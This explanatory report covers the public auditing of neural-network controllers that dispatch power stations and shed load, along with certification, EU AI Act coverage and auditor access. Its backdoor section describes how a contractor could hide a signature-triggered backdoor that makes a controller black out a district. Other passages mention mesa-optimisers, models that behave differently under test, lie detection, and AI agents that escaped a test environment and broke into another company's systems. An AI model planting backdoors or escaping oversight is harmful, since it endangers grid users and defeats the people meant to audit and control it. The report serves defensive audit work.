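# Public auditing of learned optimisers in safety-critical control systems

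## What learned optimisers decide and how control systems are certified today

A control system measures the state of a physical process, compares it with the state its operators want, and acts to narrow the difference. A thermostat does this for one room, and a grid control room does it for a whole country. In the grid, instruments measure demand and power flows, computers work out what each power station should produce, the stations receive instructions, and the cycle repeats with new measurements. Similar systems time traffic signals, run the pumps in water networks and help fly aircraft. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by the NASA researcher Goodloe, defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could cause deaths or serious damage to property or the environment.

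Many control decisions divide something limited among people or places. Traffic signals divide green time between crossing roads, and a reservoir in a dry summer may not hold enough water for every district. On a power grid, operators sometimes resort to load shedding, deliberately cutting supply to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Grid operators have long used optimisation solvers to calculate allocations. These are programs that search for the best choice under an objective and a set of limits that someone has written down. A learned optimiser is a trained model that makes the choice in place of the solver or alongside it. A public audit of a learned optimiser is meant to give people outside the company that runs it, from the regulator to a household that lost its supply, good reason to rely on its decisions or object to them.

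### From solver to network

The basic calculation on a power grid is economic dispatch, which means choosing the output of each power station so that supply meets demand at least cost. Take a grid with two stations and three districts. Station A can supply up to 100 megawatts (MW) at $20 per megawatt-hour, and station B up to 100 MW at $50. North needs 60 MW, Centre 50 and South 40, so the stations must produce 150 MW between them. With *a* and *b* for their outputs, the solver has to

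minimise 20*a* + 50*b*, subject to *a* + *b* = 150, 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 100.

This is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and the limits contain only sums of variables multiplied by constants. If such a problem has a best answer, at least one corner of the permitted region attains it, and the widely used simplex method moves from corner to corner for as long as the cost falls. Here the region is a line segment, and its corners are its two ends. The best answer is the end where A supplies 100 MW and B supplies 50 MW, which costs $4,500 an hour. The other end, where A supplies 50 MW and B supplies 100 MW, costs $6,000 an hour.

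A real grid also has transmission lines with limited capacity. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses a model of the European transmission system with 1,445 generators, 4,895 points of demand and 16,049 lines. Its solver first computes the cheapest dispatch without line limits. It then adds limits for the lines that this dispatch would overload and solves again, repeating until no new overload appears. The programme penalises each unit of overload very heavily but does not forbid it. This matters to an auditor because a "feasible" dispatch in this formulation balances supply with demand and respects the stations' limits, but may still overload a line.

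Grid operators have limited time to run this calculation. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, decides one day in advance which power stations will run, with few exceptions, according to *Learning Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2021). It then adjusts their output every five minutes. The solver has two minutes for each adjustment, according to *Just-In-Time Learning for Operational Risk Assessment in Power Grids* (2022).

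A neural network that replaces the solver takes the same inputs, the demand at every point, and returns the same outputs, a level for every station. It passes the inputs through a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple curves instead of searching for a solution. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights. The most familiar way to train a network is to solve many thousands of cases with a conventional solver, then gradually adjust the weights until the network's outputs come close to the solver's. Klamkin and colleagues train the network without solved cases, scoring it on the cost of its own answers, alongside a companion network that estimates how low the cost could go. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trying actions in an environment, usually a simulated grid, and receiving rewards or penalties. A designer might reward low cost and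 heavily penalise unserved demand.

Training alone does not ensure that the outputs sum to demand. Suppose that for the 150 MW above a network proposes 95 MW from A and 45 MW from B, which is 10 MW short. Klamkin and colleagues add a repair step after the network that raises every station's output by the same fraction of its spare capacity. A has 5 MW to spare and B has 55, so the fraction is 10/60, and the outputs become 95.8 and 54.2 MW. Supply now equals demand, and the cost is $4,625 an hour. The optimal outputs would cost $4,500 an hour, so the optimality gap is 2.8 per cent.

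Operators would accept a gap for the sake of speed. On the European model, the neural networks returned 240,000 dispatches, one for each hour of a day under 10,000 scenarios, in 0.64 seconds on one graphics processor. A conventional solver running on 24 ordinary processors needed 711 seconds. Speed matters more in optimal power flow, which adds the physics and limits of the grid, and it matters most in the alternating-current form, where the equations are nonlinear. In the tests in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), networks that predict voltages ran between 6,780 and 60,397 times faster than the solver but left small mismatches between supply and demand. Networks that predict the stations' power, which need a conventional power-flow calculation afterwards, met all demand but ran only 40 to 140 times faster.

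Speed is a much weaker reason to use a learned model for the dispatch decision that operators make every five minutes. *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch for Real-Time Energy Market Clearing* (2023) reports that ordinary dispatch typically solves within one second, and that even a version that weighs many possible futures at once took 15 to 140 seconds on average. The 711 seconds on 24 processors reported by Klamkin and colleagues likewise comes to about 0.07 seconds of computing per dispatch. Anyone who proposes a learned model for ordinary five-minute dispatch should therefore give the regulator a reason other than speed. Learned models' speed is more useful for large batches of studies and for harder problems. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes one such problem from its own control room in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). An optimal power flow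 that also allows for equipment failures takes so long that ERCOT has to limit how much it studies in real time.

Klamkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with an average gap under 1 per cent had worst-case gaps above 100 per cent on inputs of the same kind as the training data. An auditor can therefore infer little about a network's worst case from a good average.

If station B fails, A can supply only 100 MW of the 150 MW demanded, so the operator must shed 50 MW. The linear programme above then has no solution, since no permitted value of *a* reaches 150. Engineers get round this by adding three variables for the megawatts cut from North, Centre and South, each with a penalty per megawatt. If the three penalties are equal, blacking out Centre, cutting every district by a third, and taking 50 of North's 60 MW all incur the same total penalty. The solver's method then determines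 which cut is made. A simplex solver stops at a corner of the feasible region, and the equal cut is not a corner, so the whole shortage would fall on one or two districts. A network trained on that solver's answers would reproduce this pattern, even though nobody had chosen it.

### Other meanings of the term

Machine-learning researchers also use "learned optimiser" for a kind of training algorithm. Engineers normally hand-write the rule that adjusts a network's weights, but here a second, trained network supplies the rule. This algorithm runs while a model is being trained and never sends instructions to a power station, so auditors would treat it as part of the controller's history, along with the training data.

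In AI safety, a learned optimiser is a trained model that itself searches among possible actions for those that best meet an objective it represents internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) calls such a model a mesa-optimiser and warns that its objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on. A dispatch network need not be a mesa-optimiser. The networks that Klamkin and colleagues trained have four hidden layers of 256 units each and turn demands into outputs in a single pass, which leaves little room for a search. This concern is more serious for large general-purpose models that plan over many steps. It also bears on whether a model might behave differently under test, which would be a problem for trial operation.

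Here, "learned optimiser" means the trained controller, regardless of how it works internally. The people who live in Centre have a stake in who loses power, and a network can make that decision badly through crude imitation as easily as by pursuing its own objective.

### Tracing requirements to code

Certification of conventional control software depends on an inspector being able to trace requirements forward to code and code back to requirements. As Goodloe describes the practice for civil aircraft, engineers start with requirements and a safety analysis, which sets out what could go wrong and with what effect. From these they write a functional specification of the form "if condition ψ holds when system S starts, S must finish in a state where condition φ holds". They turn the specification into an architecture and then into code, and at each step they must show which requirement or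 hazard the new piece addresses. Tests must show that the software meets its requirements, does nothing unintended and tolerates the faults identified in the safety analysis.

Inspectors demand more of this when a failure could do more harm. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function in continuous use, dangerous failures must occur less than once in 100,000 hours at the lowest level and less than once in 100 million hours at the highest. DO-178C, the guideline for software in civil aircraft, sorts programs into five levels by the effect of their failure, from none to catastrophic. At the middle level, tests must execute every statement in the code. One level up, tests must also produce every outcome of each decision in the code. At the highest level, tests must also show that each condition within a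 decision can change the outcome on its own.

For example, a requirement might be that the instruction to station B never exceeds 100 MW. In a conventional program, one line of code caps the instruction at 100 MW, and the requirement's number is written beside it. A tester enters a demand that would otherwise push B to 120 MW and confirms that the program sends 100 MW. If a later edit removes the line, the test fails, and the inspector can use the number to look up which requirement the program no longer enforces.

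The largest pair of networks that Klamkin and colleagues trained has 7.4 million weights, and none of them corresponds to that line. A weight in the early layers influences every output, so a reviewer cannot point to the weights that implement a requirement or, worse, find the ones that implement something nobody asked for. Coverage testing also fails, though less obviously. The layers contain arithmetic and smooth functions but no decisions, so a single test input runs nearly all of the code and a perfect coverage score is meaningless. Goodloe considers instead adding test inputs until every neuron has fired, and judges this easy to achieve and "not very meaningful either".

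Engineers can recover part of the chain by putting ordinary code around the network. In the design by Klamkin and colleagues, a bounding function keeps each station within its limits and a repair step balances supply with demand, whatever the network's weights. Both are short, and an inspector can trace them. The network still chooses among the dispatches they permit, and that choice determines the cost and, in a shortage, who goes without power.

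Goodloe thinks the decisive question is whether engineers have an "actionable specification", a statement of the task precise enough to check a system against. They have none for a program that recognises birds in photographs, only examples, because nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a hummingbird. Goodloe's example of a better case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers know how to build such a system by conventional means, so they can say what a trained version should do. Dispatch also has a precise specification, the linear programme, and a solver can supply the right answer to any test case. Load shedding will lack one until somebody writes down who should bear the shortage. Goodloe also found no regulatory guidance for AI in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, a gap that the rules now being written for machine learning should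 begin to fill.

### Audit, certification and monitoring

Certification is a decision by an authority, or a body it recognises, to accept that a system meets a stated standard, after which the operator may switch it on. An audit is an examination in which someone independent of the builder compares the system and its records with stated criteria and reports the findings. An audit can take place before approval or years after it, and the report does not by itself grant or withdraw permission. Monitoring is continued measurement while the system runs, usually by the operator.

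In the two-station grid, certification would decide whether a network may dispatch A and B at all. After B's failure, an auditor would check whether the cuts in North, Centre and South followed the rule the authority had approved. The auditor could do this only if monitoring had recorded the demand, the state of the stations and the network's output for that hour.

It also matters who receives the answer. A regulator may have the legal power to demand weights, training data and logs, and can keep confidential any details that would help an attacker. A resident of Centre whose house has lost power sees only what the operator or the regulator decides to publish. An audit can therefore satisfy the regulator completely while the resident still has only the regulator's word to rely on.

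### What operators use in 2026

Most of the AI that grid operators have publicly described makes forecasts or gives advice. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, reports that AI moved from early pilots to "increasing operational use" in the year to May 2026. A month later, Ofgem's *AI assurance call for input* (2026) listed system balancing among the areas of deployment, along with demand forecasting, network planning, trading and customer billing. The list alone does not show that a model gives orders to power stations, because Ofgem's definition of AI covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions.

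According to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), Britain's system operator, NESO, is "exploring and scaling" AI for forecasting, optimisation and real-time decision support. Some of the tools are already useful in practice. *Volta*, a project in NESO's innovation programme, concerned an "Advanced Scheduling Adviser" for the engineers who schedule generating units from a day ahead to four hours ahead. It had a budget of £1 million and was due to end in February 2026. NESO has also commissioned design principles for a dispatch engine that would balance the whole system within its security limits.

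Yu (2026) makes the clearest statement on autonomy in *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, an independent report to the British government based on about 80 survey responses and more than 40 expert interviews. Tools to "control and operate the grid" are among the most prominent uses in the survey. Yet Yu describes the automatic execution of grid functions, within set limits, as a future capability that is "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today". The two findings are consistent if most of the tools in the survey inform a person who then acts, though Yu does not break the responses down that way.

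Documents from American grid operators, now about a year old, give a similar picture. In August 2025 ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast how much charge the batteries on its grid held and how much power its large flexible customers would draw. It was also developing a tool to find errors behind odd market prices. ERCOT listed faster optimal power flow only as a potential use, and attributed the slow pace of adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what models do. California's operator was testing an assistant based on a large language model for checking maintenance requests. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, write that operators "will retain final decision authority" and that the assistant's suggestions are advisory.

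Researchers are developing AI tools for power-grid operators. Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a system of AI agents that runs power-system analyses for an operator and discusses the results in plain language. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for tools to support operators in real time. The same programme is funding a three-year, $14.2 million project, described in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*, but that project's model will simulate how new loads affect the grid, which is a planning task.

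None of these operators describes a learned model that sends dispatch or load-shedding orders with no person in between. Such models may exist elsewhere, most likely at the edge of the grid. The UK government notes that AI already manages some electric-vehicle charging, and a person is unlikely to approve each car.

Models that only advise operators also need to be audited. The number of balancing instructions from NESO's control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000. The more instructions engineers have to issue, the less time they have to question the advice behind each one. ERCOT suggests that language models might one day recommend load shedding in an emergency. An operator with minutes to act would probably follow the recommendation, and an investigator would later want to know what it was based on, which may be impossible to establish. An expert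 quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) says that few utilities would be able to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it and why.

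## Securing the legal authority and the access to audit

To find out why Centre lost its supply, an investigator will need the operator's records and perhaps a copy of the network, which the operator may refuse to hand over. Somebody must therefore have the legal power to demand them and know how much to demand. The European Union's AI law includes such powers, but the duties that matter most for power grids will not apply until December 2027.

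### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, must manage its risks, check its training data, document its design and test it before release. The deployer, the company that uses the system, has lighter duties. A grid operator that trains its own neural network is both provider and deployer. The second point of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *AI Act*, the European Commission's guide to the law, says these uses are high-risk because the failure of such a component could endanger people's lives and health.

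The original start date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU moved it to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

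A controller already running on the new date may escape these duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties apply to older systems only if somebody substantially modifies the systems after that date. Systems meant for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The Act does not settle whether retraining the controller on new data would count as a significant change in its design, or whether a state-owned grid company is a public authority.

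Much also depends on what counts as a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Omnibus also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation" and similar functions, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

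A load-shedding controller meets the first test, because its purpose is to stop the whole grid from collapsing. A dispatch network is harder to classify, because its purpose is to cut costs. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, the provider determines the intended purpose. The provider could describe the network as performance optimisation, and the regulator would then have to show that its failure would endanger people. If ordinary code around the network keeps every station within its limits and balances supply with demand, as in the design by Klamkin and colleagues, the provider can reply that the network's errors only waste money. But a dispatch that passes those checks may still overload a line, so a regulator should ask for evidence of what happens after an overload before accepting that the network is outside the Act.

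Most grid models today advise a person, but they may still be high-risk under the Act. The Act exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does only preparatory work or does not materially influence a decision. But in draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission took the view that human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists some of the draft's high-risk examples, which include AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic and AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution or shutdown procedures. If watching the grid for anomalies is high-risk, recommending which districts to cut off probably is too. However, the draft came out before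 the Omnibus changed the definition, and the Commission describes the examples as open to updating.

### What the public cannot see

Four provisions of the AI Act limit outside scrutiny of high-risk infrastructure. All four date from 2024 and remain in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Under Article 43, the provider of an infrastructure system assesses it without an outside body, through a procedure called internal control. The provider compares its own quality management, technical documentation and development process with the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system complies. For some other products, an independent organisation known as a notified body has to examine the system. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body. The Commission can extend outside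 assessment to infrastructure without a new act of parliament, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough staff.

Article 49 requires providers of most Annex III systems to register them in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Infrastructure systems go on national registers instead, and the Act does not require governments to make those registers public. However, a provider who decides that an Annex III system is exempt because it poses no significant risk must still enter it in the EU database, even if it is an infrastructure system. A resident might therefore be able to look up a water controller that its provider considers exempt, but not one that its provider classes as high-risk.

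Article 27 requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess, before first using a high-risk system, how it could affect fundamental rights. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm those groups might suffer, how people will oversee the system and how anyone can complain. Deployers of infrastructure systems are exempt. To complete such an assessment, the operator of the two-station grid would have had to record, before any blackout, that the network might put the whole shortage on Centre.

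The last of the four, Article 86, gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers a person refused a bank loan because of a credit-scoring model's output, but not a resident of Centre who depends on a home dialysis machine and whose power is cut because of a load-shedding model's output.

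Security presumably explains some of this, since a public list of the systems that protect a grid would help anyone planning to attack it. That argument is good for the registers but weaker for the other three provisions, because a notified body has a duty of confidentiality, an operator can assess who might lose power without publishing network diagrams, and an explanation given after a blackout need not describe the grid's defences.

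Residents still have some rights. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, though such grounds are hard to find without a public register, an impact assessment or an explanation. Article 26 also obliges deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions "related to natural persons", again without an exception for infrastructure. A grid company could argue that its decisions relate to power lines, not persons. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, have a stronger position. Under Article 77 they can obtain documentation through the enforcing authority and, if that is not enough, ask for technical tests of the system. Residents who suspect that their district always loses power first therefore have good reason to approach such a body.

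### What a regulator can demand

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful, handle enforcement. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, but it left infrastructure with the national authorities. Under Article 74, the provider must give them full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient.

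Article 74 does not mention weights. A neural network's code may be only a few hundred lines, and an authority that received only the code would learn almost nothing about who loses power. Annex VII of the Act expressly allows notified bodies to request the trained model and its parameters when other means fail, but infrastructure systems never go through that procedure. An authority could argue that weights are part of the source code, or rely on its general power under EU product law to inspect embedded software, but a provider could contest both arguments. Adding trained parameters to Article 74 would remove the doubt.

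The Act gives authorities a right to request logs that the provider controls. On a power grid, the operator usually holds the logs. As a deployer, it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities. Article 78 requires authorities to request only the information they strictly need and to protect trade secrets and security interests.

### New York and aviation

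Regulators can also act under existing utility law. On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit of how the state's gas, water and electric utilities use AI. They believe that the increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). New York's Public Service Law has long allowed the state's Public Service Commission to order audits of how gas and electric companies are run, choose an independent auditor and make the company pay. A regulator with such powers can ask about a model without waiting for an AI law or proving that the model is a safety component. It can find out which utilities use which models, including those that only advise, and then decide which models to examine more closely. A general audit of AI use does not itself test any particular model.

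Aviation's long-established certification authorities are still writing their rules for machine learning. Few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to aircraft, but the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. In June EASA also extended its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of the rules, to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation whose human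 user may be absent during operation.

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have meanwhile been developing a joint process standard (ARP6983 in America, ED-324 in Europe) for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning. They planned the first issue for models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. That would include a network trained to copy a solver's answers, but not a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Both projects begin to fill the gap in guidance that Goodloe found. Regulators of power and water could adopt their practice of approving the development method as well as the finished product, though neither project addresses who should go without power or water in a shortage.

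### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose an auditor has the authority to examine the network that shed load after station B failed. The least intrusive approach is black-box access, which means querying the network. The auditor enters the three districts' demands, marks station B as unavailable, and reads off the cuts. The auditor can repeat this with as many other demands as the company allows.

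White-box access means that the auditor can inspect the network's weights and its activations, the values that pass between layers. An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the network privately, calculate how each output responds to each input, and apply proof methods that need the exact weights. Grey-box access is an intermediate level in which the company supplies some internal values but withholds the weights.

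The training data could show that the network learned its pattern of cuts from a simplex solver's answers, which the auditor could not find out from queries or weights. Logs record which version of the network was running on the night of the blackout, and what it received and returned. Without the logs, the auditor can establish how the network would respond to a given input, but not what it did that night.

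*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on queries alone. Testers who can only query a system tend to find only the failures they thought to look for. They cannot examine its parts separately, and they can seldom tell the developer what caused a failure. Explanations inferred from outputs alone are often unreliable. With the weights, auditors can search for failures much more efficiently, study the model's internal workings, and retrain it slightly to see whether unwanted behaviour emerges. The paper also recommends giving auditors documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results, which show them where to look.

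Most of their evidence comes from language and image models, and some of it is weaker evidence about a small controller. The search for failures, for example, usually relies on gradients, which give the rate at which an output changes as each input changes and so point towards worse cases. With the weights, a computer can find the gradient with respect to every input in one extra pass through the network. An auditor without them has to change the inputs one at a time. For the European grid model, which has 4,895 demands, a single step of the search takes 4,896 queries. That would be prohibitive for an auditor limited to a few thousand queries of a slow language model. But at the speed of the dispatch networks that Klamkin and colleagues trained, 4,896 queries would take about 0.013 seconds. If the company lets the auditor query a fast network freely, much of the advantage of having the weights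 disappears.

Showing that something never happens is much harder. Trying only a high and a low value for 50 of the 4,895 demands would give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing them at the same speed would take about 95 years and still leave the values in between untested. An auditor needs the weights to guarantee a limit across the whole operating domain, unless ordinary code outside the network enforces that limit and the auditor can read that code.

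### Backdoors that no query can find

Queries can also miss a deliberately hidden fault, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a concealed mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code of the kind software companies attach to updates. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

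A dishonest contractor building a controller for the European grid could add a routine that takes the last binary digit of 512 of the demand readings and checks whether those digits form a valid signature for the rest of the input. A common type of signature has exactly this length. The last digits of ordinary readings are close to random, so they practically never pass the check, and the controller gives its normal answer. Someone with the secret key can calculate which digits will pass, change those readings imperceptibly, and make the controller black out Centre.

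Queries cannot expose the backdoor, because any input on which the tampered controller behaves differently from an untampered one must contain a valid signature. An auditor who found such an input by querying would have forged a signature without the key. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody can do that with a feasible amount of computing, however cleverly they choose their queries. Passing a million test cases would therefore be no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

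An auditor who could read the code and weights would have a good chance of noticing a signature check. But in a second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the contractor uses genuine training data and the normal training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers from which training starts. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, nobody can feasibly distinguish the result from a model trained without tampering, even with access to the weights and the training data. The proof shows that inspecting the weights is not a general guarantee against backdoors, but it covers only simple networks in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. It does not establish that anyone could hide a backdoor this way in a deep dispatch network.

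Auditors can still limit the danger. They can supply the random numbers themselves and have the company repeat the training under supervision, which prevents the contractor from planting the backdoor in the second construction. They can require ordinary code around the network, so that even a triggered backdoor can choose only among the actions that this code permits. They can also ask for a mathematical proof that covers every input, including those with the trigger. A sound proof program cannot prove a false statement, so on a backdoored network it would either find the trigger, which is infeasible, or run out of time. An auditor should therefore treat an unfinished proof as a failure, even if the network has passed every test.

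### Measuring how much access is worth

Until recently, the debate about access rested mainly on arguments and individual cases. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor gains from access, more queries (which they call data) and more computing power. They trained a second neural network, a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how many layers of the audited model the probe had access to, how many queries the probe received and how many parameters it had. They repeated every combination 64 times with different random choices.

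In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with five inputs, a yes-or-no answer and a gap of varying size. The probe used 4 to 100 queries and had 500 to 200,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two average outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mostly needs more of them.

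The second task was to catch a developer who falsifies answers by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. To make this hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input for which the model gives the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by how often it rated a falsified response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. Across 1,500 classifiers, a probe that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More than about 100 queries per model brought little further benefit. Access was necessary for this task but far from sufficient, since even with every layer the average was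 only about 0.7.

The fairness result should carry over to controllers reasonably well, because the difference between the average cuts in Centre and in North is also a difference between averages of outputs, which an auditor can measure with queries alone. Choosing the cases is harder. Goyal and colleagues drew their inputs from a known distribution, half from each group, but real shortages are rare and happen in particular weather with particular equipment out of service. If the auditor queries the network with unrealistic emergencies, the result will be precise but won't measure the difference in real shortages. To choose realistic cases, the auditor needs the operator's logs or a good simulation.

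The result on falsified answers needs more adjustment. A yes-or-no answer contains almost no information about the input, but a dispatch contains an output for every station, and these must add up to the demand. If the auditor asks about 150 MW and the company returns its answer for 140 MW, the auditor can detect the fraud by adding up the outputs. A more careful company would pick another case with the same total, perhaps with the demands of Centre and South swapped, and then internal values could help. A company could also give the true answers of a better-behaved network than the one it uses. The probe wasn't trained to detect that fraud, and the substitute's internal values would be consistent with its answers. In both cases, it is more reliable for the auditor to obtain the weights, confirm that they match the installed copy by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files, and run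 the network independently, because the auditor then doesn't have to judge whether the company's answers look genuine.

The third task, detecting lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, is the relevant one for operators that consult language models. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Deeper layers added little. However, a probe with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from its training, and more access made it worse on some of them. Auditors of an assistant that recommends load shedding should therefore not treat such a detector as proof that the assistant's stated reasons are its real ones.

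### The case for secrecy

Companies have serious reasons to resist giving auditors access. Weights and training data can be trade secrets, and the data may include personal information such as household electricity use. Even ordinary queries carry a risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used them to reconstruct features of a model, extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation. In infrastructure, an attacker could also use the gradients that help an auditor find the worst case. A dispatch network would be easy to steal because the file is small. At the usual four bytes per weight, the largest pair of networks that Klamkin and colleagues trained would take up about 30 megabytes.

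These are good reasons to control access but not to refuse it. The company can have auditors work on an isolated computer on its premises and take away only their findings. Casper and colleagues recommend combining such physical measures with technical limits and legal duties of confidentiality. Auditors of American grid security already examine sensitive material under similar restrictions, and cryptographic methods can prove some facts about a model without revealing its weights. Some companies in the supply chain also have a weaker claim to commercial secrecy than others. A firm that sells control software has competitors who would like to see its model, but a grid operator with a regional monopoly has no competitors in dispatch, and its customers pay for the software through their bills. A regulator can require operators to write the auditor's right of access into the contract before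 they buy a model, while the supplier still wants the sale.

Goyal and colleagues propose bargaining over access, data and computing power together, so that a company that will not reveal its system's internals might offer more queries instead. Their results support this trade for measuring fairness gaps but not for detecting falsified answers, where the probe did no better than guessing no matter how many yes-or-no answers it used.

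Access that depends on a company's goodwill can be very narrow. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the incident. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A grid regulator that had to negotiate access after a blackout might get similar terms.

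The minimum access an auditor needs depends on the questions the audit must answer, so a regulator should settle those questions before it asks for access. Where the table lists queries, we assume that the auditor may query the controller freely.

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the controller break a limit in a particular test case? | Queries | Documentation describes only the intended behaviour |
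| Would it cut one district more than another on average? | Many queries, with realistic shortage cases | A few cases give a large error, and unrealistic ones mislead |
| Did it cut one district more than another last winter? | Logs of inputs, cuts and operators' changes | Queries show only what the model would do |
| Can any input in the operating domain make it break a limit? | Weights and the surrounding code, or the code alone if that enforces the limit | Queries cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs |
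| Did the company answer the auditor from the installed network? | Weights, and a fingerprint of the installed copy | A substitute network can give consistent answers and internal values |
| Why did Centre lose power on a given evening? | Logs, and queries to the version then in use | The current version may behave differently |
| Did the network learn a pattern of cuts from its examples? | Training data and records of the training method | The finished model does not reveal where a habit came from |
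| Has somebody planted a backdoor? | Supervised retraining with the auditor's own random numbers, and the surrounding code | Queries cannot find some backdoors, and weights may not reveal them either |
| Are a language model's stated reasons for its advice the real ones? | No known level of access settles this | Lie detectors with full access did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie |

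## Writing allocation rules as claims that can be checked

An auditor with the weights, code and logs can establish what the network did after station B failed. To judge whether the network did anything wrong, the auditor also needs a standard set beforehand, according to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). A duty to "keep the lights on fairly" is too vague, because after a blackout the operator could defend almost any pattern of cuts as fair.

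A checkable rule has this form:

for every input *x* in the domain *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in the permitted set *F*(*x*).

Here *x* is everything the controller receives, including the three districts' demands and the state of the stations. *X* is the operating domain, *f* is the controller, and *F*(*x*) is the set of outputs the rule allows for *x*. This set must vary with the input because a 50 MW cut is right only when the grid is 50 MW short.

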